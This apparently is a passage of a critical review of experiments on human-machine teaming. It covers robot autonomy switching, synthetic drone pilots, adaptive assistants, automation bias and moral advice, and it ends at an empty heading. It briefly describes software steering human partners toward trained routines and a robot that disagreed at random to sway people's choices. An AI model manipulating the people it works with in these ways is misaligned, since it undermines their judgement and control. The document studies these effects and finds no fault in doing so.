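With the joypad alone, participants took an average of 366.3 seconds. They were significantly faster, averaging 327.9 seconds, when they could also choose to let the robot drive itself. When the software could switch modes too, they averaged 349.5 seconds, which was not significantly different from either of the other times. The experiment therefore supports giving operators an autonomous mode they can choose to use, but gives no support for letting the software make that choice.

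Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to what they call conflict for control. For example, an operator might drive towards a hazard sign to read it. The software measured her progress towards the middle of the room, so it would register poor progress and take over. If she hadn't finished looking, she would take the robot back, and a few seconds later the software could take over again. Participants switched control an average of 9.1 times when only they could do so. When the software could also switch, the average total rose to 15.1, including 3.4 switches by the software.

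Runs in which the software made more switches also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or slower drivers may have triggered the software more often. Participants' comments favour the first explanation, at least in part. Many said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times and felt unable to drive freely.

The software worked as its designers intended, and the operator was making poor progress by its measure, but it had no information about her change of goal. A human colleague would probably have asked what she was doing before taking over the joypad.

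In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) gave the software information about the operator's attention and intended destination. A webcam tracks her head to judge whether she is looking at the screen, and another program uses the robot's path and direction to estimate where she is driving it. If she looks away while the robot is moving under her control, the software takes over. If she is watching and seems to be exploring something of interest, the software leaves her in control, even if the robot is behind schedule.

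Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site. By the experimenters' count, conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 per run, and the participants' own reports showed a similar drop. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for this fall, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so the p-value is probably a misprint and the fall was probably significant. The time to finish hardly changed.

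The new version seems clearly better than the old one, and it is encouraging that a modest amount of information about the operator halved the conflicts. But Panagopoulos and colleagues did not test a version in which only the operator could switch. That version would have no conflicts of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show that software switching is worth having while the operator is alert and in contact with the robot. The case for it is stronger when she is not alert or the link is lost, because a robot that has lost its link can't rely on her to switch.

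### The effect of practice

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, checked how much practice might have distorted such comparisons. They had 20 people drive the same simulated course five times. For ten of them, only the driver could switch the robot's autonomy level, while for the other ten the software could switch it too. Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to pass a driving test.

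Practice made both groups about 10 seconds faster between the first run and the fifth. By then the operator-only group took 280.1 seconds and the group whose software could also switch took 281.6, so giving the software that power made almost no difference. An expert took 272 or 273 seconds, so even after about an hour and a quarter the participants had not reached their best. The researchers conclude that the advantage of mixed initiative in the earlier simulation came partly from learning.

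Practice effects are a problem for many experiments on autonomy. If people do the manual version first and the autonomous version later, they will look better with autonomy even if it does nothing. Varying the order helps, and Rebensky and colleagues did this with their drones. But beginners may still gain more from autonomy than experienced operators would, because a beginner who labels targets slowly has more time to save.

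### An assistant that adjusts its own autonomy

A machine could also change how much it acts on its own without taking over anyone's controls. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) describes a computer game in which a person and a software agent sort deliveries in an office. Some jobs need both. For example, only the person can pick up documents, and only the agent can pick up the labels that go on them.

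Fifty people played, ten with each of five versions of the agent. With no autonomy, the agent carried out commands and otherwise stood idle or continued its last job. With low autonomy, it asked what to do when a problem came up. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval, and with high autonomy, it acted and then told the person. The fifth version moved between these levels by fixed rules. One rule was to bring a label if the agent was confident about which colour the person needed, and to ask if it was unsure. This rule came partly from a pilot study, in which participants were irritated when the agent brought a blue label for a green document.

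The paper's abstract reports that teams performed best with the adaptive agent, but none of the differences in average score was statistically significant. The averages were 220 points for the adaptive agent, 210.9 for high autonomy, 206 for no autonomy, 203.3 for moderate and 197.4 for low. Scores within each group typically varied by more than 30 points, so the results are compatible with both a useful benefit from adaptation and no benefit.

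The agent's autonomy did clearly affect one part of the job, accepting deliveries. Teams with the high-autonomy or adaptive agent accepted significantly more of them than the other teams. People could see only what was in front of them and often missed the doorbell, while the agent always knew when it rang. People also gave the high-autonomy and adaptive agents about half as many commands as they gave the agents with low or no autonomy.

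Autonomy helped most where the agent had information that the person lacked, which makes sense because asking permission to answer a door that only the agent has noticed takes time and gives the person little to decide. The low-autonomy agent had the lowest average score, slightly below the agent that never took any initiative. It may have done worse because it interrupted people with questions without offering an answer, but the differences are so small that this is only a guess.

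### Short missions without danger

The runs in these experiments lasted about four to eight minutes. Real supervisors may watch a screen for hours before anything goes wrong, whereas people are unlikely to get bored in five minutes with a new target every 12 seconds. The drone experiment may therefore understate how many errors people miss when a machine acts without needing their approval. It may also overstate the time that autonomy saves, because its participants had only about ten minutes of instruction and a three-minute practice mission.

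The participants also knew roughly how unreliable the drones were, and the number of errors stayed the same from one mission to the next. An operator who is told that one answer in ten is wrong has a reason to keep checking. In the field, reliability might fall from 92 to 60 per cent when the enemy starts using camouflage nets, and the operator would have to work this out from the pictures. Experimenters could test whether operators do so by changing the error rate halfway through a mission without telling them.

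Most participants were students or other young adults without professional experience of such work. Panagopoulos and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and call for tests with expert operators. Experts would probably drive better by hand, which would leave less for autonomy to improve. They might also notice sooner that a machine is failing, or be more attached to their own way of driving and therefore more likely to take control back from the software.

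Nobody could get hurt in the drone experiment, and its main score gave every target the same weight, so mistaking a friendly soldier for an enemy lowered the score no more than mistaking a neutral one for a friend. With lives at stake, an operator might open every photograph the drones had already marked as solved and lose most of the time the veto level had saved her. Or she might check fewer of them. Rebensky and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people under a heavy workload relied on automation even when they didn't trust it.

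## Experiments with a machine as a team member

In the drone and driving experiments, people supervised machines or shared control with them. Other researchers give a machine a job that a person would normally do in a team, and keep that job the same throughout. They can then give the same job to a person and see what changes.

### A synthetic pilot

One series of experiments used a simulated reconnaissance drone with a crew of three. The navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed and altitude at each target. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate only by text message. For each target, the navigator should send the pilot the details. The pilot and photographer should then agree on a speed and altitude, and after taking the picture, the photographer should tell the other two whether it is good. If the navigator's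 message comes late, the drone may arrive too high or too fast for a usable photograph.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the use of software as a pilot. US Air Force researchers had built this "synthetic teammate" as a model of human thinking, with about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 as a pilot, compared with the human pilots' average of 767.

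Thirty teams then flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each. Ten teams had the software as their pilot and ten had a novice. In the other ten, an experimenter who knew the job flew the drone and asked teammates scripted questions, so that information reached the right person in time. Students filled the other roles. Each team started a mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, missed targets and slow photography.

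| Pilot | Average team score | Trend over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 293.1 | Fell between the first and the fifth |
| Novice | 248.6 | No significant change |
| Experienced | 397.6 | Rose between the first and the fourth |

The teams with an experienced pilot did significantly better than the others. The difference between the software teams and the all-human novice teams was 44 points, or about half a standard deviation, and was not significant (p = .18). McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that the software teams performed as well as the novice teams. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an experiment with ten teams of each kind could easily miss a real difference of that size.

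The software also stopped interacting with its crew in four of its missions (8 per cent), even when people sent it well-structured messages. The researchers treated those four scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes sense for measuring how well the software works as a teammate when it is running, but a fire service deciding whether to buy it would want to count the failures.

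The software also had weaknesses that the team score does not show. Teams with the software processed targets less efficiently than teams with a novice, and the software had the lowest individual pilot score of the three groups. It had beaten human pilots when its partners were simple programs, but it did worse than novices when its partners were people. Cooke and colleagues had predicted that it would do better by itself than as a team player.

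### Pushing and pulling information

Team members can push information by sending it before anyone asks, or pull it by asking. For example, the navigator can push the next target's altitude limit by sending it while the drone is still on its way, so that the pilot doesn't have to ask. Pushing usually requires some idea of what the other person will need. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, people volunteered more about their own status as they gained experience.

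Crews with the software asked for information more than they volunteered it. Asking takes time. In another of the group's experiments, people opened text messages an average of 10.5 seconds after they were sent. At that rate, a question and its answer take about 21 seconds even if nobody needs time to think or type.

Some of the stiffness came from the software's limited grasp of language. It struggled with varied phrasing, so the researchers gave participants a template for writing to it. They acknowledge that they could have spent longer improving its comprehension but were keen to study how the team interacted. It is hard to tell how much of the crews' rigid communication was due to having a machine as a member and how much was due to the template.

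The experienced pilots' teams scored 149 points more than the novices' teams, which shows how much a crew can gain from one member who manages the flow of information. Since the experimenter's questions followed a script, software could probably ask many of them too, but it would also need to understand the answers.

### Unexpected obstacles

In missions on this simulator, the researchers introduced surprises such as a new target or a break in communications between two team members. They measured team situation awareness by whether the people who needed to act noticed the change and dealt with it in time.

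A scoping review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports that teams of people and machines score significantly lower on this kind of measure. It attributes the lower scores to software that doesn't anticipate or coordinate well, and describes mixed teams as structurally rigid and struggling to reorganise when something new happens. Lyons and colleagues also report that synthetic teammates responded more slowly to changes in these experiments.

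For example, suppose the navigator learns of a new target between two planned ones. She might tell a human pilot, "Skip the bridge, we'll get it on the way back", and he would understand that only the order had changed. With a machine pilot that accepts only messages in a set form, she would have to break the new plan into a series of standard instructions while the drone was still flying towards the bridge.

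The comparison with novices is less clear than the review suggests, however. In the results that Cooke and colleagues summarise, the software crews scored level with the novice crews on situation awareness, and both scored below the crews with an experienced pilot. These results show that the software handled surprises worse than a skilled person. It may also have been slower than a novice, but it is not clear that its crews noticed or solved fewer problems than novice crews.

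Surprises are also hard to measure by text chat. In an all-human experiment, people mostly failed to notice when the researchers cut their communications, because they were used to waiting for replies.

### When people only think the pilot is a machine

A machine might change a team because of what it does, or because people behave differently when they think it is a machine. Cooke and colleagues separated these effects by giving all 20 crews a human pilot in the next room and telling half of the crews that the pilot was a computer.

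The two groups scored almost the same, 256 for crews that expected a computer and 259 for the others. People who expected a computer rated the pilot as a better team member and were more willing to work with that pilot again. They also sent more suggestions, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a need to control the machine, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

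When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent of those who expected a computer said yes. The question may have prompted that answer, but there is still some doubt about how firmly they had believed the pilot was a computer. With that caveat, the label alone had little effect on scores, which suggests that the software crews' inefficiency came mostly from the software's behaviour.

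Replacing a person with software doesn't always make a team less efficient. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency-response task. The mixed teams had higher scores and better situation awareness than the all-human teams. How well people thought their team understood the situation together did not predict its score. If a task mostly requires sending the right resources to the right place, and software is good at that, replacing a novice could easily help. Replacement seems less likely to help in the drone task because every photograph depends on a conversation.

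### Brain activity in a search team

In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) tried to detect changes that scores and questionnaires might miss. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of two people searching a burning virtual building for 16 victims. The mission commander led the search and logged the victims, while the safety officer monitored dangerous gas levels. When asked, a third team member, the navigator, suggested where to go.

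The navigator was a robot in some trials and a researcher posing as a participant in others. Another researcher secretly controlled the robot from behind a curtain and played recorded suggestions, so that it was as competent as the human navigator. Each pair did five three-minute trials with each navigator, in varying order. The paper reports 22 teams in one place and 21 in another.

Teams found an average of 4.72 victims per trial with the human and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither participant reported less mental effort with the robot. The commanders trusted the robot less than the human, although both gave the same information. But before the experiment, the participants had introduced themselves to the human navigator and planned an imaginary picnic together, which may have been enough to make the human navigator seem more trustworthy than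 a robot they had just met.

The clearest change in teamwork was that teams stopped to talk and plan for longer with the robot, an average of 6.2 seconds compared with 1.0 second with the human. The 6.2 seconds is still only about 3 per cent of a trial, and the time varied a lot between teams.

For individual work, the researchers looked at theta waves, slow brain waves that other studies have linked to mental workload and to thinking about other people. The commanders had less theta activity at one site, above and behind the right ear, when they worked with the robot. The researchers found no significant change at the other sites they compared, and none in the safety officers.

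For teamwork, they measured whether the timing of one person's brain activity consistently led or lagged behind the other's. If *x* is positive when the first signal leads and negative when it lags, the measure is:

Synchrony = |average of *x*| / average of |*x*|

If *x* takes the values 2, 1 and 3, the first signal always leads and synchrony is 6/6, or 1. If *x* takes the values 2, −1 and −1, the leads and lags cancel out and synchrony is 0. Synchrony was slightly higher with the robot at a few sites, most consistently at one on the left side of the head, where it rose from 0.373 to 0.382 across all frequencies.

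Spenceley and Mehta conclude that a robot fundamentally alters taskwork and teamwork, whatever its capabilities. The evidence is much too weak to support this. They report six significant increases in synchrony. If they tested all 32 electrodes in four frequency bands and for all frequencies together, they made 160 comparisons, and about eight would be significant by chance alone. They describe this part of the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

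It is also hard to infer what people were thinking from such signals. Less theta activity at one site might mean that the commander thought less about the navigator's intentions, which could be sensible if she believed it was a robot. It doesn't show that her social abilities had declined. Teams with higher synchrony found fewer victims, but a lost team might have high synchrony because both people are searching for the same way out. The researchers averaged the signals over whole trials, and these averages can't show what happened when the navigator spoke.

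Recordings like these can support the narrower claim that people may respond differently to a robot even when they rate their effort the same. Researchers could choose one site and one frequency band in advance, then check whether the change reappears in new teams just after the robot makes a suggestion.

### What counts as a team

Reviews can show whether such results form a pattern, but reviewers have to decide which experiments are comparable. In 2022, O'Neill and co-authors reviewed research on human-autonomy teams. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese counts 76 studies of interdependent teams in which an autonomous agent had its own role and significant agency.

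*Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) draws on this review to argue that researchers have mostly designed autonomous agents to perform a particular task on their own. The resulting teams tend to work as the sum of their parts. The paper also reports mixed findings on how much autonomy an agent should have. In some studies people found highly autonomous partners easier to work with, while in another they preferred a moderate level. People with poor spatial skills gained the most from extra autonomy in the agent.

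In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 studies from 53 papers by how the members depended on each other, whether they could swap roles, who led and who talked to whom. They found five main types. The largest, with 18 studies, was the "AI assistant", in which software makes a recommendation and one person decides. The next largest, with 11, consisted of teams of at least three with separate roles, shared leadership and free communication. This type includes teams that photograph targets from a drone. The smaller types included pairs and larger teams whose members could do each other's jobs.

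In 34 of the 54 studies, the team was one person and one AI, and only five studies dealt with disaster response. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between such different teams, and their doubt seems justified. A person who accepts or rejects a label for a photograph doesn't have to tell the software where she is, wait for it to open a door or stop it from blocking her way. Their search used the phrase "human AI team", so they may have missed experiments in papers that referred to robots or autonomy instead.

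### Better than a person, or better than both

Suppose a person identifies 70 per cent of vehicles correctly, software identifies 80 per cent, and the two together identify 76 per cent. An army that compared the pair only with the person would call the pairing a success, but a comparison with the better of the two would show that the software is more accurate without her.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. Spenceley and Mehta cite the meta-analysis for the claim that interdependent teams can outperform both a person and an AI, which may be true of some combinations but was not the average result.

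The stricter comparison is useful for decision aids because the person and the software can often do the same job separately. If the software is better at recognising vehicles, an army could let it do this alone, though it might have other reasons to keep a person involved. In a collapsed building, neither the rescuer nor the robot could complete the rescue alone, so it makes more sense to compare the team with another possible team than with the better of its two members. The other team could be the same crew with a simpler robot, or with a person in the robot's role, as in the synthetic pilot experiment.

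Teams with a robot can also fail in different ways from people using a decision aid. A decision aid mostly does harm when a person accepts its bad advice or rejects its good advice. A robot can be right about everything and still slow the crew down by arriving late, blocking a stairwell or failing to report what it found. But it can also bring back information that nobody else could get, so poor average results for decision aids don't show that robot teams will do badly. The meta-analysis is more relevant to the part of a rescue where software classifies a sound and a person decides whether to accept the classification.

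### Findings that depended on simple machines

Most machine partners in the older experiments followed fixed procedures, which affects some findings more than others. The synthetic pilot needed a template because of the language software of its time. That software may also partly explain the pilot's slow reactions and its crews' habit of asking for information instead of volunteering it. A pilot built on a current language model would probably cope much better with ordinary messages, but it might still send messages at the wrong moment or fail to notice that the photographer was waiting. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

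The benefit of an experienced pilot did not depend on the software, because those crews were entirely human, and neither did the effect of being told that the pilot was a computer. A human operated the robot in the brain-activity study, so the study offers some evidence about how people react to a robot of equal competence, but very little about how they would react to a real robot's mistakes.

### Machines that adapt to new partners

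A search robot might work with a different crew every week, and its designers can't record in advance how each crew behaves. Designers often train the software with many simulated partners instead, hoping that real people will resemble some of them. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that variety isn't enough, because software can learn to cope with every partner without working especially well with any. They tested an alternative in Overcooked, a computer game in which players share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup.

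Their method first creates a pool of simulated teams. As well as points for soup, each simulated player gets a bonus for actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely:

Influence bonus = max(chance of response given the action − chance without knowing the action, 0)

If a teammate's chance of picking up an onion soon rises from 30 to 50 per cent when the player puts one on the counter between them, the bonus is 0.2. With several teammates, the method averages the bonus over them. Another bonus rewards unusual actions, so that the teams don't all settle on the same routine.

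The software then learns to recognise which team in the pool the current game most resembles. It estimates the quality of the current teamwork by weighting each team's past performance by the degree of resemblance:

Quality = sum of (resemblance × past performance)

Suppose the pool has a good team with a performance of 0.9 and a poor one with 0.2. If play looks 30 per cent like the good team and 70 per cent like the poor one, quality is 0.41. If the mix shifts to 60 and 40 per cent, quality rises to 0.62. During training, the software receives a bonus for such improvements, so it learns to steer its partners towards routines that worked for other teams.

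Sheng and Paleja tested it with 30 people. Ten played alone with the software and the other 20 played in pairs with it. They all tried three kitchens and three versions of the software, including two trained by earlier methods called MEP and GAMMA that rely on varied partners. That gave six combinations of kitchen and team size, and the new method did significantly better than both older ones in two of them:

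| Setting | New method | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, ingredients passed along a chain | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, each dependent on the others for items | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

Players in these games had to rely on each other. In the first game, the p-value for the comparison with GAMMA was .0039, the lowest the test can produce with ten people after correction, which implies that all ten scored higher with the new method. The results in the other four settings are inconclusive, because a study with ten people or ten pairs in each condition can detect only large or very consistent differences.

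The game also removed much of what makes teamwork difficult outside a laboratory. Participants weren't allowed to talk, and the game waited until every player had chosen an action, so nobody could fall behind. Even so, the software did worse in one three-player kitchen than a simple strategy designed by a person, and participants trusted machine teammates less than human ones. A crew might also have a good reason to abandon a routine that had worked for others, such as a member's injured hand. Software that steered the crew back towards that routine would be adapting to the teams it had trained with instead of the one it was working with.

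## Experiments on how autonomous machines change human choices

Sheng and Paleja trained their cooking software to steer its partners. A machine can also change people's choices without being designed to, sometimes just by disagreeing with them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) paired people with a robot that disagreed with them at random as they decided whether to fire missiles in a simulation.

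### A robot that disagreed at random

Each participant flew a simulated drone to 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, and could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. To make the stakes feel serious, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

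The robot warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. In fact it couldn't process the images. It disagreed with half of each person's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
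| Correct final answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy in the laboratory, averaged over all 12 trials, therefore fell from 72 to about 63 per cent. People also kept some ability to tell when they had been wrong. If the trials on which the robot disagreed were typical, people in the laboratory gave up an estimated 53 per cent of their correct answers on those trials and 72 per cent of their wrong ones.

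The online figure of 41.3 per cent is harder to explain. If people had given up right and wrong answers equally often, about 45 per cent of their final answers would have been correct. The paper reports that they gave up wrong answers more often, so the figure should have been higher than that. The robot may, by chance, have disagreed on trials where people had done unusually well. Until someone checks this, the laboratory figure is safer to use.

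Whether this was automation bias is also debatable, because the only evidence against the robot was a faint memory. In the laboratory, people who changed their answer had been 49 per cent confident in it, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing an answer would be sensible for someone who believed the robot was better, but that belief was a mistake because the robot had given no sign of being good at the task.

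Participants' one clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. It disagreed in half of the trials, whereas a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time in about a third, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. But over 12 trials that means six disagreements instead of four, and few people would notice the difference while trying to remember symbols.

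Neither experiment had a human adviser, so they can't show that people defer more to a machine than they would to a colleague who guessed.

### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared AI and human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft, which was partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

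People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. The recommendation would have contradicted them in about half of those rounds, so they changed their answer in at most 46 per cent of disagreements, less often than Holbrook's participants did. They changed their answer most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the algorithm more often than the human.

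Horowitz and Kahn focused on how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent further up the index, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it more accurately.

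The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Switching includes following good advice, so the drop in switching among the most knowledgeable people could mean that they ignored more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. The drop is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A bigger problem is that most participants could barely do the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart does no worse, on average, by following advice that is right half the time, and can't see when that advice is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people accept advice than about when they accept advice that contradicts what they can see.

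### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians. The paper gives the rates as 14 and 23 per cent in its tables but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the rates. By the text's figures, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for one still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the civilians did so about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in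 9 per cent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so needed less help. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice switched less often. The two surveys were also three years apart, and far more people began using AI tools in that time.

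The cadets' different treatment of tested and untested advisers is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned those descriptions at random. An army would want this caution about untested advisers, but in this experiment the descriptions did not reflect the advisers' accuracy. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets who trusted the well-tested one more gained nothing.

### Following a robot out of politeness

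People may follow a robot out of kindness as well as trust. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game, played with a humanoid robot, in which people picked bricks of different values. On the first move they could see a brick of the highest possible value, but in around 30 per cent of cases they gave it up for one they couldn't see that the robot had indicated. The researchers attribute this to trust or overtrust, but also suggest that some people may have wanted to be kind to the robot.

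*Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites another experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research. A rescuer ten hours into a search through rubble probably wouldn't have that motive. Both motives could make people look more trusting in a laboratory than they would be at work. But people might also follow a robot more at work than in a laboratory, for example if their commander expected them to.

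### Whose lives to save

Unlike the questions about symbols and aircraft, a moral choice may have no right answer, and an adviser could change it by changing how much weight a person gives to different lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 62 US military cadets after three months of command exercises. During the exercises, 41 cadets had a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 had a person. The robot and human advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

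Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers die and all the civilians live, with 6 million deaths, to one in which all the civilians die and all the soldiers live, with 4 million. Most cadets initially chose one of the three options in between.

The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice. Nearly all the others ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had.

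The robot and the person seem to have been about equally persuasive (48.8 and 47.6 per cent), but with only 21 cadets in one group, the true difference could be as large as about 26 percentage points in either direction. The three months together may also have mattered less than their length suggests, since one cadet with a human adviser wrote that they didn't remember who the adviser was.

No group answered the question three times without advice, so it isn't clear how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order. The second recommendation may have been more effective because it came last, or because most cadets already leaned towards protecting civilians. Their first choices and comments such as "This was my original answer" support the latter explanation.

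Real advisers rarely argue against their own recommendation a few minutes later. If the exercise had stopped after the first piece of advice, nearly half of the cadets would have acted on a choice that almost all of them dropped after hearing the opposing advice. Tossell and colleagues recommend that machines giving moral advice present competing values at the same time. This seems sensible given their results, though they tested only recommendations given one after another.

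### Looking at everything and seeing less

People may check something less carefully when a robot has already inspected it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a participant examined.

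One group worked alone. The other double-checked pictures of boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3, a statistically significant difference. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed.

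If that is right, an organisation can't tell from the time people spend checking a machine's work whether they are checking it properly. A rescuer could open every photograph a robot had marked as empty, look at each one for ten seconds, and still miss a hand in the corner of the frame.

Cymek and colleagues interpret the result as social loafing, which means making less effort in a team than alone. But the group with the robot may have missed more defects because they had less practice at finding them and less reason to expect them. They had gone through 240 pictures in which every defect was already marked, while the other group had been finding defects by themselves. The first group might have missed just as many if a computer had printed the marks, with no robot or team involved.

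The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers advertised two separate studies, one about working with a robot and one about visual inspection, and people knew which they were joining. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people put cotton balls into gift bags, alone or with a partner. The experimenters found no difference in performance, although people with a robot partner tended to report less effort.

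A partner's reliability seems to affect how carefully people work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which studied pairs of human inspectors, notes that past research found no loafing when the first inspector was only moderately reliable. A poor partner could even make people work harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore supervise a better robot less carefully, just as participants in Rebensky's drone experiment tended to leave more errors uncorrected when the drones acted first.

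The better robot can still be a good choice. In the circuit-board experiment, it marked 91 of the 96 defects, and with the 3.3 that people added, the team would have found about 94. A person working alone would have found about 81, assuming they found all defects at the same rate as the five the robot missed. Through inattention, the team missed about one more defect in 96, which may be acceptable in a factory but would be harder to accept if each defect were a person trapped under rubble.

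### Using a machine's help while keeping authority

People may take a robot's advice because they want to hand over the decision, or only because they want the work to go faster. The cadets in Tossell's experiment mostly seem to have wanted to decide for themselves. In at most 8 per cent of their explanations, they said they were simply following the adviser. One called the robot "useful for intel" but didn't particularly trust its advice, and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some cadets who changed their choice after the robot's advice gave reasons of their own, such as the lower number of deaths. The advice may have persuaded them before they found these reasons.

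The share of West Point cadets who found AI exciting exceeded the share who didn't by 79.5 percentage points, but slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the young civilians, considerably more agreed than disagreed. These are general attitudes, and a cadet who held them might still let an AI make a decision at the end of a long shift.

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, observed how often people accepted help in an air-traffic game. Thirty-one people each played 24 missions of up to 40 seconds, guiding aircraft past enemy fire. A software agent recommended routes, with false-alarm and miss rates of 10 per cent. Players could accept a recommendation with one click, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

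Players accepted advice in 1,688 of 8,195 recorded decisions, or 21 per cent. This low rate may have explanations other than a strong preference for control. Players might not have noticed a recommendation in time, or might have steered an aircraft several times after ignoring a single piece of advice. They also accepted less advice on harder missions, when they had more to watch.

The agents wore one, two or three stars on an army-green shirt, and each player held a two-star rank. Some agents looked human and others looked like machines. The odds that players accepted a recommendation were 1.56 times as high for a one-star agent as for a three-star one. Gall and Stanton had expected people to trust the human-looking superiors more than the subordinates. People may find it easier to take advice from an assistant because accepting it leaves them in charge.

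However, the players may not have thought of the agents as having ranks. When asked to rate each agent on a scale from 1 to 7 as a leader or a follower, they gave all six almost the same score, between 3.75 and 3.95. Gall and Stanton acknowledge that readers should treat their results on rank with caution. The analysis of acceptance also seems to treat thousands of decisions by the same 31 people as independent, which makes chance differences look more certain than they are.

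To find out whether people want to give up authority, researchers would have to remove the practical advantages of doing so. They could let people choose between deciding themselves and leaving the decision to the machine, with the same result and workload either way.

### Who gets the blame

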